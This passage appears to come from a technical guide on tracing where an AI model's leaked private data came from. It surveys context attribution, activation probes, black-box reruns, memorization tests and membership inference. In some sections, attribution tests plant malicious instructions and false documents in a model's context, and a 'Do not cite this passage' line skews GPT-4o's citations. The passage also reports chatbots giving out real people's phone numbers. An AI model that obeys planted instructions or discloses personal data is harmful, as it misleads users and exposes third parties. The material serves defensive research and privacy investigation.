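The contact list scores 20.6, using natural logarithms, if removing it lowers the number's probability from 0.9 to one in a billion, and 0.05 if removing it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90. Testing every passage in a 200-passage context takes 201 runs of the model, one with the full context and one with each passage deleted.

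*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates these scores with less computation. It reuses the model's calculations for all the text before the deleted piece, which made it about 1.6 times faster in practice. It can also delete whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered, and it can run the deletions on a smaller model from the same family. On one question-answering benchmark, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Combining these shortcuts made the scoring more than 300 times faster.

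The small model can mislead a leak investigation because its weights may not hold the private record that the large model memorized. Deleting the contact list could then have a large effect on the small model's output and none on the large model's. An investigator can use the small model to find suspicious passages, but should confirm the result on the original model. Like leave-one-out, AttriBoT can also miss a passage if a duplicate remains in the context.

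ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, deletes many pieces at once. It works in three steps.

1. Keep or drop each sentence of the context at random, with a chance of 1/2, and record the probability of the original answer. Do this 32 times.
2. Convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, and fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences that were present. The fitting procedure pushes most sentences' weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few.
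3. Use each sentence's weight in this linear model as its score.

Thirty-two runs were enough even in an example with 98 sentences, because the number needed depends mainly on how many sentences affect the answer. This takes about 32 times as much computation as producing the answer. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in documents, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential more than 95% of the time.

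Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to struggle when many pieces hold the same information. The more copies there are, the fewer runs leave out all of them. With two copies of a number, both are missing in about 8 of the 32 runs, which gives the linear model some examples to learn from. With five copies, all of them are missing in only about one run.

TracLLM splits the context into a few large groups of passages, scores each group, and keeps the best ones. It then splits those in half and repeats the process until each group is a single passage. The scores combine leave-one-out, the result of showing the model a group alone, and a version of the Shapley value. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on a model with 8 billion parameters. They put the same malicious instruction into a long document five times, or five false documents into a retrieval store, and used each method to pick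 the five passages most responsible for the resulting wrong answer. The table gives precision, the share of the picked passages that were planted, as a range over three data sets for each attack.

| Method | Planted instructions | Planted documents | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.21–0.25 | 0.61–0.74 | 0.7–3.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–464 |
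| Showing each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 | 2–5 |
| ContextCite, with 500 runs | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–648 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–645 |

Leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, did badly because each planted passage had four others that could replace it. Showing the model each passage alone took seconds and did almost as well as TracLLM, because any one planted passage could mislead the model. But when Wang and colleagues planted two texts that worked only together, this method found 14% of the planted instructions and 36% of the planted documents, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%.

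TracLLM returns as many passages as the investigator requests, whether or not they affected the answer, so someone still has to delete them and rerun the model. Wang and colleagues did this in a loop on a context with ten planted instructions. They deleted the five passages that TracLLM returned, checked whether the answer had changed, and ran TracLLM again if it had not. The loop stopped after 2.11 rounds on average and found 80% of the planted passages. In a leak investigation, it would also catch duplicate copies of the leaked text. If the model still gives the same answer after the loop has emptied the context, its weights alone are enough to produce that answer.

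These methods usually score sentences or passages, which is too coarse when one sentence holds a name, a diagnosis and a phone number. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores single tokens. For each token in the context, it stores the model's internal numbers for the words just before it. When the answer contains a digit, the method finds the places in the context where these numbers are most similar to the ones the model had just before that digit, and uses the tokens there to predict the digit. A context token gets credit if it helps to predict the digit that the model produced. Xiao and colleagues report an accuracy 11 to 23% above earlier methods on two benchmarks. But the method makes this prediction outside the model and doesn't rerun the model without the suspected text. If the contact list holds the number, its digits can get credit even when the model produced them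 from its weights.

### Text that influenced an answer and text that supports it

An investigator wants to know which text caused the model to produce Dana's number. Many products instead show links or citations, which usually identify text that agrees with the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call identifying the cause contributive attribution and identifying agreeing text corroborative attribution. Either can occur without the other. A web page that contains Dana's number supports the answer even if the model produced the number from its weights. Or the model may misread a contact list and give Ana's number as Dana's, in which case the list caused an answer that no text supports.

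Citations are also easy to manipulate. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one in their main test, to cite the documents behind its answers. Its precision on planted documents was 0.77 to 0.88, but it fell to between 0.37 and 0.55 when they added "Do not cite this passage" to those documents, which could still mislead the model.

One answer can also draw on both the context and the weights. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, gave nine models up to 50 facts about a Wikipedia topic and asked each to describe it. With longer contexts, about 70% of the statements in the answers followed from the supplied facts and about 30% did not, even though the facts largely agreed with what the models produced unaided. Some of the 70% could also have come from the weights, because the study counted every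 statement that matched the supplied facts as coming from them. The models are two years old, but a current assistant could likewise take Dana's phone number from a document and add a home address from its weights. Each private detail therefore needs its own rerun.

### When the weights hold the number too

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley can tell these cases apart. To get text whose origin they knew, they started with 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. For each question, they chose three relevant passages from a collection they would use to fine-tune the models and three from a collection they would leave out. They shuffled the six passages and had GPT-4o join them into one smooth document, keeping track of where each part came from.

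The test covered three open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning put new knowledge into the weights. When the models answered without any passages, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

None of the four methods shows whether a passage's content came from the context or the weights, so Trinh and colleagues added a rule to turn scores into labels. They labeled high-scoring passages as context sources and low-scoring ones as already covered by the weights, since removing those had made little difference. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also depended on how well the model could produce the answer with no context.

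The researchers then measured the share of passages that each method labelled correctly. They used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without help and the original model could not. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Every method was close to that on every model, and the best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama. Moving the cut-off between high and low scores didn't help on either of the two smaller models.

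The methods also ranked the passages differently after fine-tuning. Agreement between the rankings before and after was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The same document can therefore look important or unimportant depending on what the model learned in training. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM generally fell after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, because they depend on the model's internal numbers, not the probability of the answer.

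Deleting a document from the context doesn't change the model's weights, so this test can't detect knowledge stored there. In effect, the weights hold a second copy of the record that the operator can't delete. The equivalent test would be to retrain the model without the record, and Liu and colleagues note that an exact version needs a full training run for every item tested.

Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that they used fine-tuning as a stand-in for ordinary training, because developers don't publish what their models were trained on. Pre-training may store knowledge differently, and some of the supposedly new passages may already have been in the models' pre-training data. The researchers also adapted the four methods themselves, for a task the methods weren't designed for, so a better adaptation might score higher.

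The choice of questions also made a result near chance likely. The fine-tuned model could answer all of them with no passages, so deleting any one passage, familiar or new, was unlikely to change the answer. The correct label also records whether a passage was in the fine-tuning data, not whether the model used it for that answer. The study is therefore strong evidence that low scores don't reveal training data, but it doesn't undermine ablation when the weights don't contain the information. For example, if the probability of Dana's number falls to one in a billion without the list, that is still clear evidence that the model relied on the list.

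The study also found the two-copies problem in ordinary text. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 32B gained as much accuracy from the three passages TracLLM ranked highest as from the full context. Deleting those three removed only 44% of that gain, because the model could still get much of the same information from the other passages.

### Reading the source from inside the model

Researchers also look at the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers that go with reading from the context or recalling from the weights.

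In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) trained probes on prompts that contradicted the model's weights, such as a statement that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan. If the model answered "Japan", it had used the context, and if it answered "the USA", it had used its weights. The best probe identified the source with 87% accuracy.

An operator can apply this idea without building a probe by changing the last three digits of Dana's number in the contact list and rerunning the model. If the model gives the altered number, it follows the list when the list and the weights disagree, but it may behave differently when they agree. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) objects to training on contradictions for this reason, since it confuses where an answer came from with how the model settles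 a conflict.

Their data set, AttriWiki, avoids contradictions. For each fact from Wikipedia, they used three kinds of prompt to test whether the model could supply a missing name unaided. They removed the name from the passage if it could, so that the model had to recall it, and otherwise left the name in, so that the model had to read it. They recorded the activations while the model completed a sentence with the name. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model's probes on 64% of its examples and tested them on another 20%.

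Their main measure, macro-F1, averages performance over the two answers, "context" and "weights". A perfect probe scores 1 and a guess scores about 0.5.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New Wikipedia facts, probes that combine several layers | 0.91–0.96 |
| Two other question-answering data sets | 92% to over 99% correct |
| Prompts that contradict the weights | 0.77–0.81 |
| Right answer planted in an unrelated passage | 0.72 |
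| Context and weights both sufficient | 87% labelled "context" |

These scores are much better than those in the Trinh study, but the tasks differ. Brink and colleagues trained their probe on cases in which only one source was available. When either source alone was sufficient, the probe usually labeled the source "context", and nobody knows whether that was right. The researchers' interpretation that models prefer the context is plausible, but an investigator could not rely on the probe in these cases, which are the only ones where ablation cannot identify the source.

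Some of the probe's success may also come from the wording of the passages. A classifier given only the text, and not the model's activations, scored 0.65 to 0.68. The planted-answer result suggests that the probe partly responds to whether the answer appears in the context, which is a serious weakness for testing whether the model copied it.

Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which an operator that rents a model from a developer usually doesn't have. Brink and colleagues also had to train a new probe for each model, and fine-tuning the model would often mean training the probe again. They left numbers and dates out of the facts they chose for AttriWiki, so the reported scores may not hold for phone numbers, bank balances or dates of birth, and the probe would need to be tested on such data.

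### Rerunning from the outside

Dana can't delete documents from the assistant's context or read its probabilities. But if the leak came from a public chatbot, Dana can switch off whole sources and ask again, keeping everything else the same.

1. Save the original answer with the date, the model's name and the settings, because the developer may change the model without notice.
2. Open a fresh account with no history and turn memory off, which removes stored memories and earlier conversations.
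3. Turn web search off, along with any connected apps.
4. Ask the original question in a new conversation each time. Leave the phone number out of the question, since that would put it in the context.
5. Repeat the question many times and count the answers that contain the number.
6. Turn search back on, change nothing else, and repeat the question the same number of times.

The counts estimate the probabilities that an operator could read directly. If the number appears in 40 of 100 answers with search on and in none of 100 with search off, search made the difference. When no answer contains the number, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3 divided by the number of runs, with 95% confidence. So 100 runs without a hit are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. If the original leak had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, Dana could easily see no leaks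 at any setting.

For a leaked paragraph, an exact match is too strict, because each rerun may be worded differently. Wang and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, and replaced the probability with BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. They used BLEU in their test with two texts that worked only together, so the approach can work without access to probabilities. For a phone number, Dana only needs to check the digits.

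If the number still appears in a fresh account with search, memory and connected apps off, the model's weights are almost certainly enough to produce it, provided that the settings do what the company says. Dana can check the result through the developer's programming interface, which normally gives the model no memory or search unless the request includes them. The interface may use a different model version or different hidden instructions, though, so a different result may not contradict the first. In a Munich lawsuit over song lyrics, the evidence against OpenAI included answers that ChatGPT gave with web search switched off.

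Such a result doesn't prove that the original answer came from the weights, because the assistant may have found the number through search that day. But it means that removing a web page won't be enough to stop the leak.

If the number appears only in the account where the leak happened, a stored memory or an earlier conversation is the likely source, and the user should copy the saved memories before deleting any. If the number never appears again, Dana learns little. The page may have gone offline, the developer may have updated the model or added a filter, or the original answer may have been a rare guess. A fault that mixes users' data may also be impossible to reproduce. For example, repeating a question would not recreate the cancelled requests that caused the ChatGPT fault of March 2023.

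If the model repeatedly outputs the same leaked nine random digits with the suspected prompt text, retrieved documents and tools all removed, that is strong evidence that it is recalling them from its training data. The evidence is weaker when the data follows a pattern, such as an email address built from a person's name, because the model could guess the same address every time. In that case, matched controls are needed to tell recall from a guess.

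## Did the model recall the data or guess it?

A model can make up a phone number it has no record of, and that number may belong to a real person. In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes one of the people affected, a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number. As in the WhatsApp case, the number could have come from the training data, a web search or a guess, and we can't tell which from the calls.

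Guo also covered the work of Yael Eiger and two collaborators, who study how people can use chatbots to find a particular person's details, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). Novak, who writes for the technology site Gizmodo, tried this by asking several chatbots for Novak's own number. ChatGPT returned an old address and a number that Novak had used for many years before moving to Australia. Both appear in a PDF of a public-records request that Novak sent to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016. When Novak asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave one that belonged to a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to give a phone number, but their weights or a search might still have been able to supply one.

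### What a working number proves

If half the numbers in a range are in use, half of all well-formed guesses reach a real person, so an assistant that makes up 1,000 phone numbers in a day gives out about 500 real people's numbers. Complaints come only from people whose numbers are in use. That the Israeli developer's number is real is therefore weak evidence that Gemini had a record of it.

The right number for a named person is much stronger evidence than just a working number. We can compare the two findings using a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a finding if the model had a record, divided by its chance if the model was guessing. The table uses UK mobile numbers, which have nine free digits, and assumes that a model with a record gives a working number 90% of the time and the named person's current number 50% of the time.

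| Finding | Chance with a record | Chance with a guess | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number is in use | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| The number belongs to the named person | 0.5 | 1 in a billion | 500 million |

An investigator might start by believing that a guess is 1,000 times more likely than a record. After learning that the number works, they should still favour a guess by about 560 to 1. After learning that it belongs to the named person, they should favour a record by 500,000 to 1.

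Even if chatbots guessed the mobile numbers of a million named people every day, a guess would be right only about once in 1,000 days. Office numbers are easier to guess because a company's lines often share everything except the last four digits. Given the shared digits, a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the rest, so a million such guesses a day would produce about 100 correct ones.

An assistant that gives the correct number for a named person had a record of it, but the answer doesn't show where that record was. Novak thinks ChatGPT took the old number from the PDF, and its answers seemed to involve a search, which would make the source a retrieved document. But the PDF is also old enough to have been in the training data. Repeating the question many times with search turned off would help to show which source ChatGPT used.

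Checking only whether a number belongs to the intended person can make recalled data look like a guess. ChatGPT gave a number that was wrong for the reporter Matt Novak but belonged to another person of the same name. A guess would almost never produce such a match.

### A number that kept coming back

The case of the Spanish engineer is harder, because chatbots wrongly gave his phone number for several unrelated businesses. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) identifies him only as Fernando. People called and wrote to him about a pharmacy refund, a used mountain bike, a mango delivery in Toledo and a car wash. When he could confirm the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash. ChatGPT gave his number once, with text in Cyrillic, to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

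Fernando has had the line since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may have appeared on business pages that ended up in the training data, Radar Digital reports. José Hernández-Orallo, who researches AI at Cambridge and Valencia, suggested that the models may have generated it without any such page in their training data. Language models don't pick digits evenly, so some combinations can come up repeatedly.

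A model that guesses phone numbers can produce the same one repeatedly if its guesses are uneven. Most Spanish mobile numbers begin with 6 and have eight more digits. If Gemini spread its guesses evenly over these numbers, each guess would have a 1 in 100 million chance of being Fernando's number, and nobody would expect to see it twice. But if one digit at each position had a 50% chance of being chosen, the number made up of those digits would appear in one guess out of 256. With many people asking for business numbers, its owner would get a steady stream of calls.

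Models' tendency to favour certain digits also weakens the argument that two companies' assistants are unlikely to produce the same number by coincidence. That argument assumes the models guess independently, but models trained on much the same web text could favour the same digits. A page in both models' training data is still a good explanation for the match. A web search for Fernando's number found nothing, which is evidence against a page that is still online but not against one that has since disappeared.

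Google told El País, the Spanish newspaper that first published the story, that the cause might be a hallucination. That doesn't establish where the number came from, because an assistant also gives a false answer when it recalls a real number from an old page and attaches it to the wrong pharmacy.

Google could test the two explanations by turning search off and asking Gemini for the phone numbers of several hundred invented Spanish businesses. If the model is guessing and tends to produce certain digits, it should return a small set of numbers repeatedly, including Fernando's. If his is the only number that comes up often, it becomes more likely that the number came from a page in the training data.

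### When the prompt gives the answer away

Personal details often follow patterns, so a model can produce the right one without having memorized it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested how much this inflates reports of leaks. They used three models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, all trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, so they could search the training data.

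They collected email addresses and phone numbers from mC4 in 32 languages and gave each model the 100 tokens that came just before the private detail. They counted a hit if the model's most likely continuation contained the exact address or number. They then measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt:

overlap = (length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the private detail share) / (length of the private detail)

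Suppose a page in the training data lists Dana's fax number, 07700 900124, followed by Dana's mobile number, 07700 900123. If the prompt includes the fax number, it already contains the first ten of the mobile number's eleven digits, so the overlap is 10/11, or 0.91. A model that copies the fax number and changes the last digit can get the mobile number right by luck. If the prompt contains no digits, the overlap is 0. Luo and colleagues adapted this basic measure to the formats of emails and phone numbers.

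| Model size (parameters) | Emails recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 0.23% | 0.03% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| 13 billion | 1.08% | 0.23% |

These rates are low, and most of the hits came from prompts with strong hints. For the largest model, the average overlap was 0.90 for the emails it recovered and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among emails with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate fell to almost zero. The researchers recovered phone numbers only when they included prompts with much higher overlap, and many of those prompts contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed by one or two digits.

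A second experiment used prompts closer to what a stranger would type into a chatbot. The researchers gave the models a person's name and other details and asked for the missing email address or phone number. The hit rate was 0.04% to 0.06% for emails and below 0.01% for phone numbers. The largest model recovered 172 email addresses, 143 of them Gmail, and the part before the @ sign was nearly always the person's name. All the recovered phone numbers were Russian, and their digits were always part of the email address in the prompt.

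In the same test, when the prompt gave strong hints, the models could also recover details of people who were not in the training data, which memorization cannot explain.

The result doesn't show that models never recall private details. A hit with high overlap may still be a memorized record, because the hint makes it impossible to tell recall from guessing. The recovery rates in the table rise with model size, and all three models are far smaller than the leading ones. Luo and colleagues looked mainly at pre-training and did not test fine-tuning or specialized extraction attacks.

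Larger deployed products do recall long stretches of their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) recounts that researchers extracted verbatim training text from ChatGPT in 2023. It also reports that commercial models could reproduce long passages of copyrighted books, and in some cases almost entire books. A book is much longer than a phone number and often has many copies online, so these findings don't show how often such models recall a single person's details.

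Low overlap also doesn't prove recall. The measure counts shared characters, so it misses other kinds of hints, such as a company rule that turns desk numbers into mobile numbers. An investigator needs a way to measure how predictable the answer was, whatever made it predictable.

### Comparing the suspect with matched controls

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, propose such a test, which scores the suspected text against matched controls.

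A model can repeat a passage in its prompt whether or not it was trained on that passage. ChatGPT, for example, can repeat a quotation from Star Trek that was probably in its training data, and it can also repeat prose that somebody has just written. Cooper and colleagues tested this with 3,000 passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 3,000 from outside it. The model repeated both groups at essentially the same rate, so a successful repetition gives no information about whether the passage was in the training data.

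The same mistake can be harder to spot when someone searches for a prompt that produces the target text. An earlier research team looked for unusual prompts that would make a model produce a chosen sentence, and treated success as evidence of memorization if the prompt was shorter than the sentence. The method worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated that result with Llama 2 13B, then got the same model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after its training ended. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't establish that. Likewise, if someone tries hundreds of prompts until a chatbot produces Dana's number, that alone doesn't show that the model memorized it.

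The test works as follows.

1. Choose controls from the same kind of source as the suspected text, with the same format and length, that were certainly not in the training data.
2. Fix the model, the prompt and the scoring method. The usual score is the probability that the model generates the text.
3. Score the suspected text and every control in exactly the same way.
4. Count how many controls score at least as high as the suspected text, and compute

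p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of controls. If the model had not trained on the suspected text, its score would be like one more draw from the controls' scores. It would be equally likely to land at any rank, so it would come first among 1,000 scores only once in 1,000 times.

To test Dana's number, an investigator could find 999 people whose mobile numbers first went online on the same kind of conference page, after the model's training ended. Each prompt would give a person's name and job title, followed by "mobile:". The score would be the probability the model assigns to that person's real number. The table shows the results for different outcomes.

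| Controls that score at least as high as Dana | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.005 |
| 49 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.401 |

The investigator has to choose an acceptable false positive rate before looking at the scores. With 999 controls and a rate of 1%, Dana's number must score strictly higher than the tenth-highest control. The smallest p-value that 999 controls can give is 0.001, so no score could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. That limit requires at least 9,999 controls.

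Because of this floor, the p-value can hide how strong the evidence is. If the best control scores one in 100,000 and Dana's number scores 0.9, the p-value is 0.001, the same as if Dana's number had barely beaten the best control. Cooper and colleagues therefore also measure the margin, the number of powers of ten between the score and the threshold. In this example, the margin is almost five.

The p-value is the chance of a rank at least this high if the number was not in the training data, not the probability that the model guessed. It applies to one number at a time, so false alarms add up when many numbers are tested. Suppose an operator tests 100,000 customers' phone numbers at a threshold of 0.001, and the model has memorized 20 of them. Even if the test flags all 20, it will also flag about 100 others by chance, so only one flagged number in six will be a real case. A single complaint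 about a number that has already appeared in an answer is a better starting point, because it gives the investigator a reason to suspect that number in particular.

### Short and predictable text

Cooper and colleagues tested how often ordinary text looks memorized. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before OLMo 2's training cut-off and 5,000 from 2024, after the cut-off. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether the model's most likely continuation exactly matched the next 10 tokens.

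The model completed 7.54% of the passages from its training data. The test's false positive rate, which the researchers set using the 2024 passages, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54, or 24%) were therefore of a kind the model also produces on text it has never seen. The comparison doesn't show which individual matches were false.

With 50-token endings, the model completed only 0.74% of the training passages, but the false positive rate was 0.04%, and even that came from a single control passage that turned out to be in the training data. Longer endings therefore produced fewer matches but stronger evidence of memorization. When the researchers used probabilities instead of exact matches, a 10-token ending counted as memorized if the model gave it a probability of at least about 0.95, while the threshold for a 50-token ending was only about nine in a million.

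The test can support a conclusion about Dana even though a phone number has at most about ten tokens. The short Wikipedia endings failed because they were predictable, such as the name of a country or a common phrase. Nine random digits are hard to predict, so nearly all the controls in Dana's test should score close to one in a billion. With a short fact such as "Dana lives in London", the controls would often score just as high as the real answer, and the test would correctly find no evidence of recall.

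The result depends on how well the controls match. If Dana's number has an easy pattern, such as 07700 900900, and the controls have ordinary numbers, the model can seem to have memorized Dana's number when it has only completed the pattern. The same can happen if the company assigns numbers by a rule that applies to Dana but not to the controls. The investigator should then use as controls colleagues whose numbers follow the same rule and were not online before the training cut-off.

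A control can also turn out to have been in the training data. In a test on books, Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, published after the model's cut-off, as the control for *The Hunger Games* by the same author. The newer book quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen many times, so the researchers removed such quotations before setting the threshold. Leaving them in would have made the threshold too high, which can hide real recall but won't make a guess look like recall.

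Sometimes there are no good controls. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, which are almost certainly in the training data and whose author is dead, so there will be no new ones to use as controls. An investigator could use other detective fiction but would have to say that the comparison is looser. Controls chosen after the fact have further problems, which also affect membership inference, the statistical test of whether a record was in a training set.

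### When the test finds nothing

Even if Dana's number doesn't beat the controls, the weights may still hold it. The test limits false positives but not false negatives. The model may produce the number after a different prompt, such as the exact words that came before it on the original web page.

A test can also miss memorized text because of how it checks for a match. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% of Wikipedia sequences when they required an exact match and 2.57% when they allowed small differences. For some sequences, the probability of an exact match was zero but the probability of a close match was above 0.85. Checking only the most likely continuation misses more memorized text. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the most likely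 continuation from Llama 1 13B was slightly wrong, but the model would produce the exact text about once in seven attempts.

Dana's number could be hidden for similar reasons. The original page may have written it as +44 (0)7700 900 123, and a test that scores only "07700 900123" could miss most of the probability. The investigator should add up the probabilities of all the usual formats, for Dana's number and for every control. Trying several prompts is also sensible, but the investigator must fix the list in advance and use the same list for the controls. Otherwise Dana's number gets more chances to score high than the controls.

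### Memorized text that the model would almost never produce

Passing the test also doesn't always explain a leak, because the model may be too unlikely to output the passage. In the book experiment, Cooper and colleagues scored overlapping 50-token passages with Llama 3.1 70B and used a later book by the same author to set each threshold, which fell between 10^-27 and 10^-21. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but the model would be likely to reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. A passage with a probability of 10^-21 would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if it passes the test and the model can produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

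In a leak investigation the private data has already appeared, so the investigator should ask how likely the weights were to produce it in the number of times people asked. If the model gives a text with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the model gives Dana's number a probability of one in a million with an empty context. That is 1,000 times the chance of a random guess, and if no control comes close, it is good evidence that the weights hold something about the number. But if one employee asked once, the weights alone had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. The chance of it appearing at least once would be about 1% over ten thousand questions and about 63% over a million. Unless very many people had asked about Dana, the investigator should go back to the trace and look for a document, stored memory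 or tool result that made the number much more likely.

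## Can a test show that a record was in the training data or the document store?

If Dana can't get a chatbot to repeat the leaked mobile number, Dana may still want to know whether the developer trained on the conference page that lists it, and an employee may want to know whether a company assistant can search a file about them. Membership inference is an attempt to answer such questions from the system's behaviour alone. The matched-control test of Cooper and colleagues detects only memorized text, but training on a page once usually changes the weights a little without enabling the model to recite the page. A membership test is designed to detect that small change.

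### Scoring a record

The simplest score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × (log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token T | all earlier tokens))

Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so a loss test classifies a record as training data if its loss falls below some threshold. But loss mostly measures how predictable a text is. The confidentiality notice at the bottom of an email has a low loss even if the model never trained on that email, so the test can wrongly classify it as training data. The test can also miss a page of unusual surnames that the model did train on, because its loss is still high.

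Some tests try to correct for this using only the model being tested. One compares the model's loss on the text with the text's size after compression with zlib, a common compression program. Another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens.

A better correction uses a reference model that did not train on the record. If both models find Dana's page equally hard, the page is probably just hard. The likelihood ratio attack, known as LiRA, takes this furthest. The tester trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of data, so about half of them see any given record, and then computes

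likelihood ratio = P(observed loss | trained with the record) / P(observed loss | trained without it)

Suppose models that trained on Dana's page have an average loss of 2.10 on it, models that didn't have an average of 2.14, and losses in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the chatbot's model has a loss of 2.09, the likelihood ratio is about 20, which is evidence that the model trained on the page. If its loss is 2.12, the ratio is 1, so the result is not evidence either way.

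### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But an accusation is based on the few records with the highest scores, and a test can rank records fairly well on average while being wrong about most of those few.

Suppose an operator checks 100,000 customer records, of which 200 really were in the training data.

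| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Members it flags (true positive rate) | 70% | 10% |
| Non-members it flags (false positive rate) | 20% | 0.01% |
| Average of its accuracy on the two groups | 75% | 55% |
| Real members among the flagged records | 140 of 20,100 (0.7%) | 20 of about 30 (67%) |

Test A looks much better on average, but almost all of its flags are false alarms. A flag from Test B is useful evidence of membership, even though the test misses nine members in ten. The better studies therefore report the true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate.

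### How well the tests work on language models

Early membership inference tests looked promising, with AUCs of around 0.8, according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). But those studies used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and texts from after it as non-members. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers then beat the best reported tests on several of these benchmarks with simple classifiers that never queried the model. This worked because older and newer texts differ in topic and style.

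In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's training records could be told apart from records it wasn't trained on. They drew both groups from the same collection, the Pile, and the tests often did barely better than guessing.

Those tests may have been weak because they used no reference models. To find out, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. When models were trained for one pass over their data, which is common in large training runs, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. With ten passes, it reached 0.80. For many records that were in the training data, the chance that the test identified them was close to 50%, and the result could change with the random order of the data. Stronger tests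 therefore find a modest signal, but an outsider can't train even one reference model for a leading commercial model.

Tests without reference models had not improved much by October 2026. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They matched members and non-members on wording, and on date and quality where they could, and checked that a classifier using only the words scored 0.50. The best tests, including the old zlib comparison, had an average AUC of 0.68. Scores were highest on curated maths problems. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, so a badly matched comparison can easily affect the score more than the test itself does.

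These tests do no better on personal data. Luo and colleagues ran eight of them on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, in 25 languages, and the results stayed close to chance.

Banaei and colleagues made the clearest measurement, because they had a near-perfect reference. They re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training and replaced about 0.2% of the data with their own documents. A coin flip decided which document from each of 7,814 matched pairs to insert. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, had already released a run with the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents. An outside investigator would not have a matching run to compare against.

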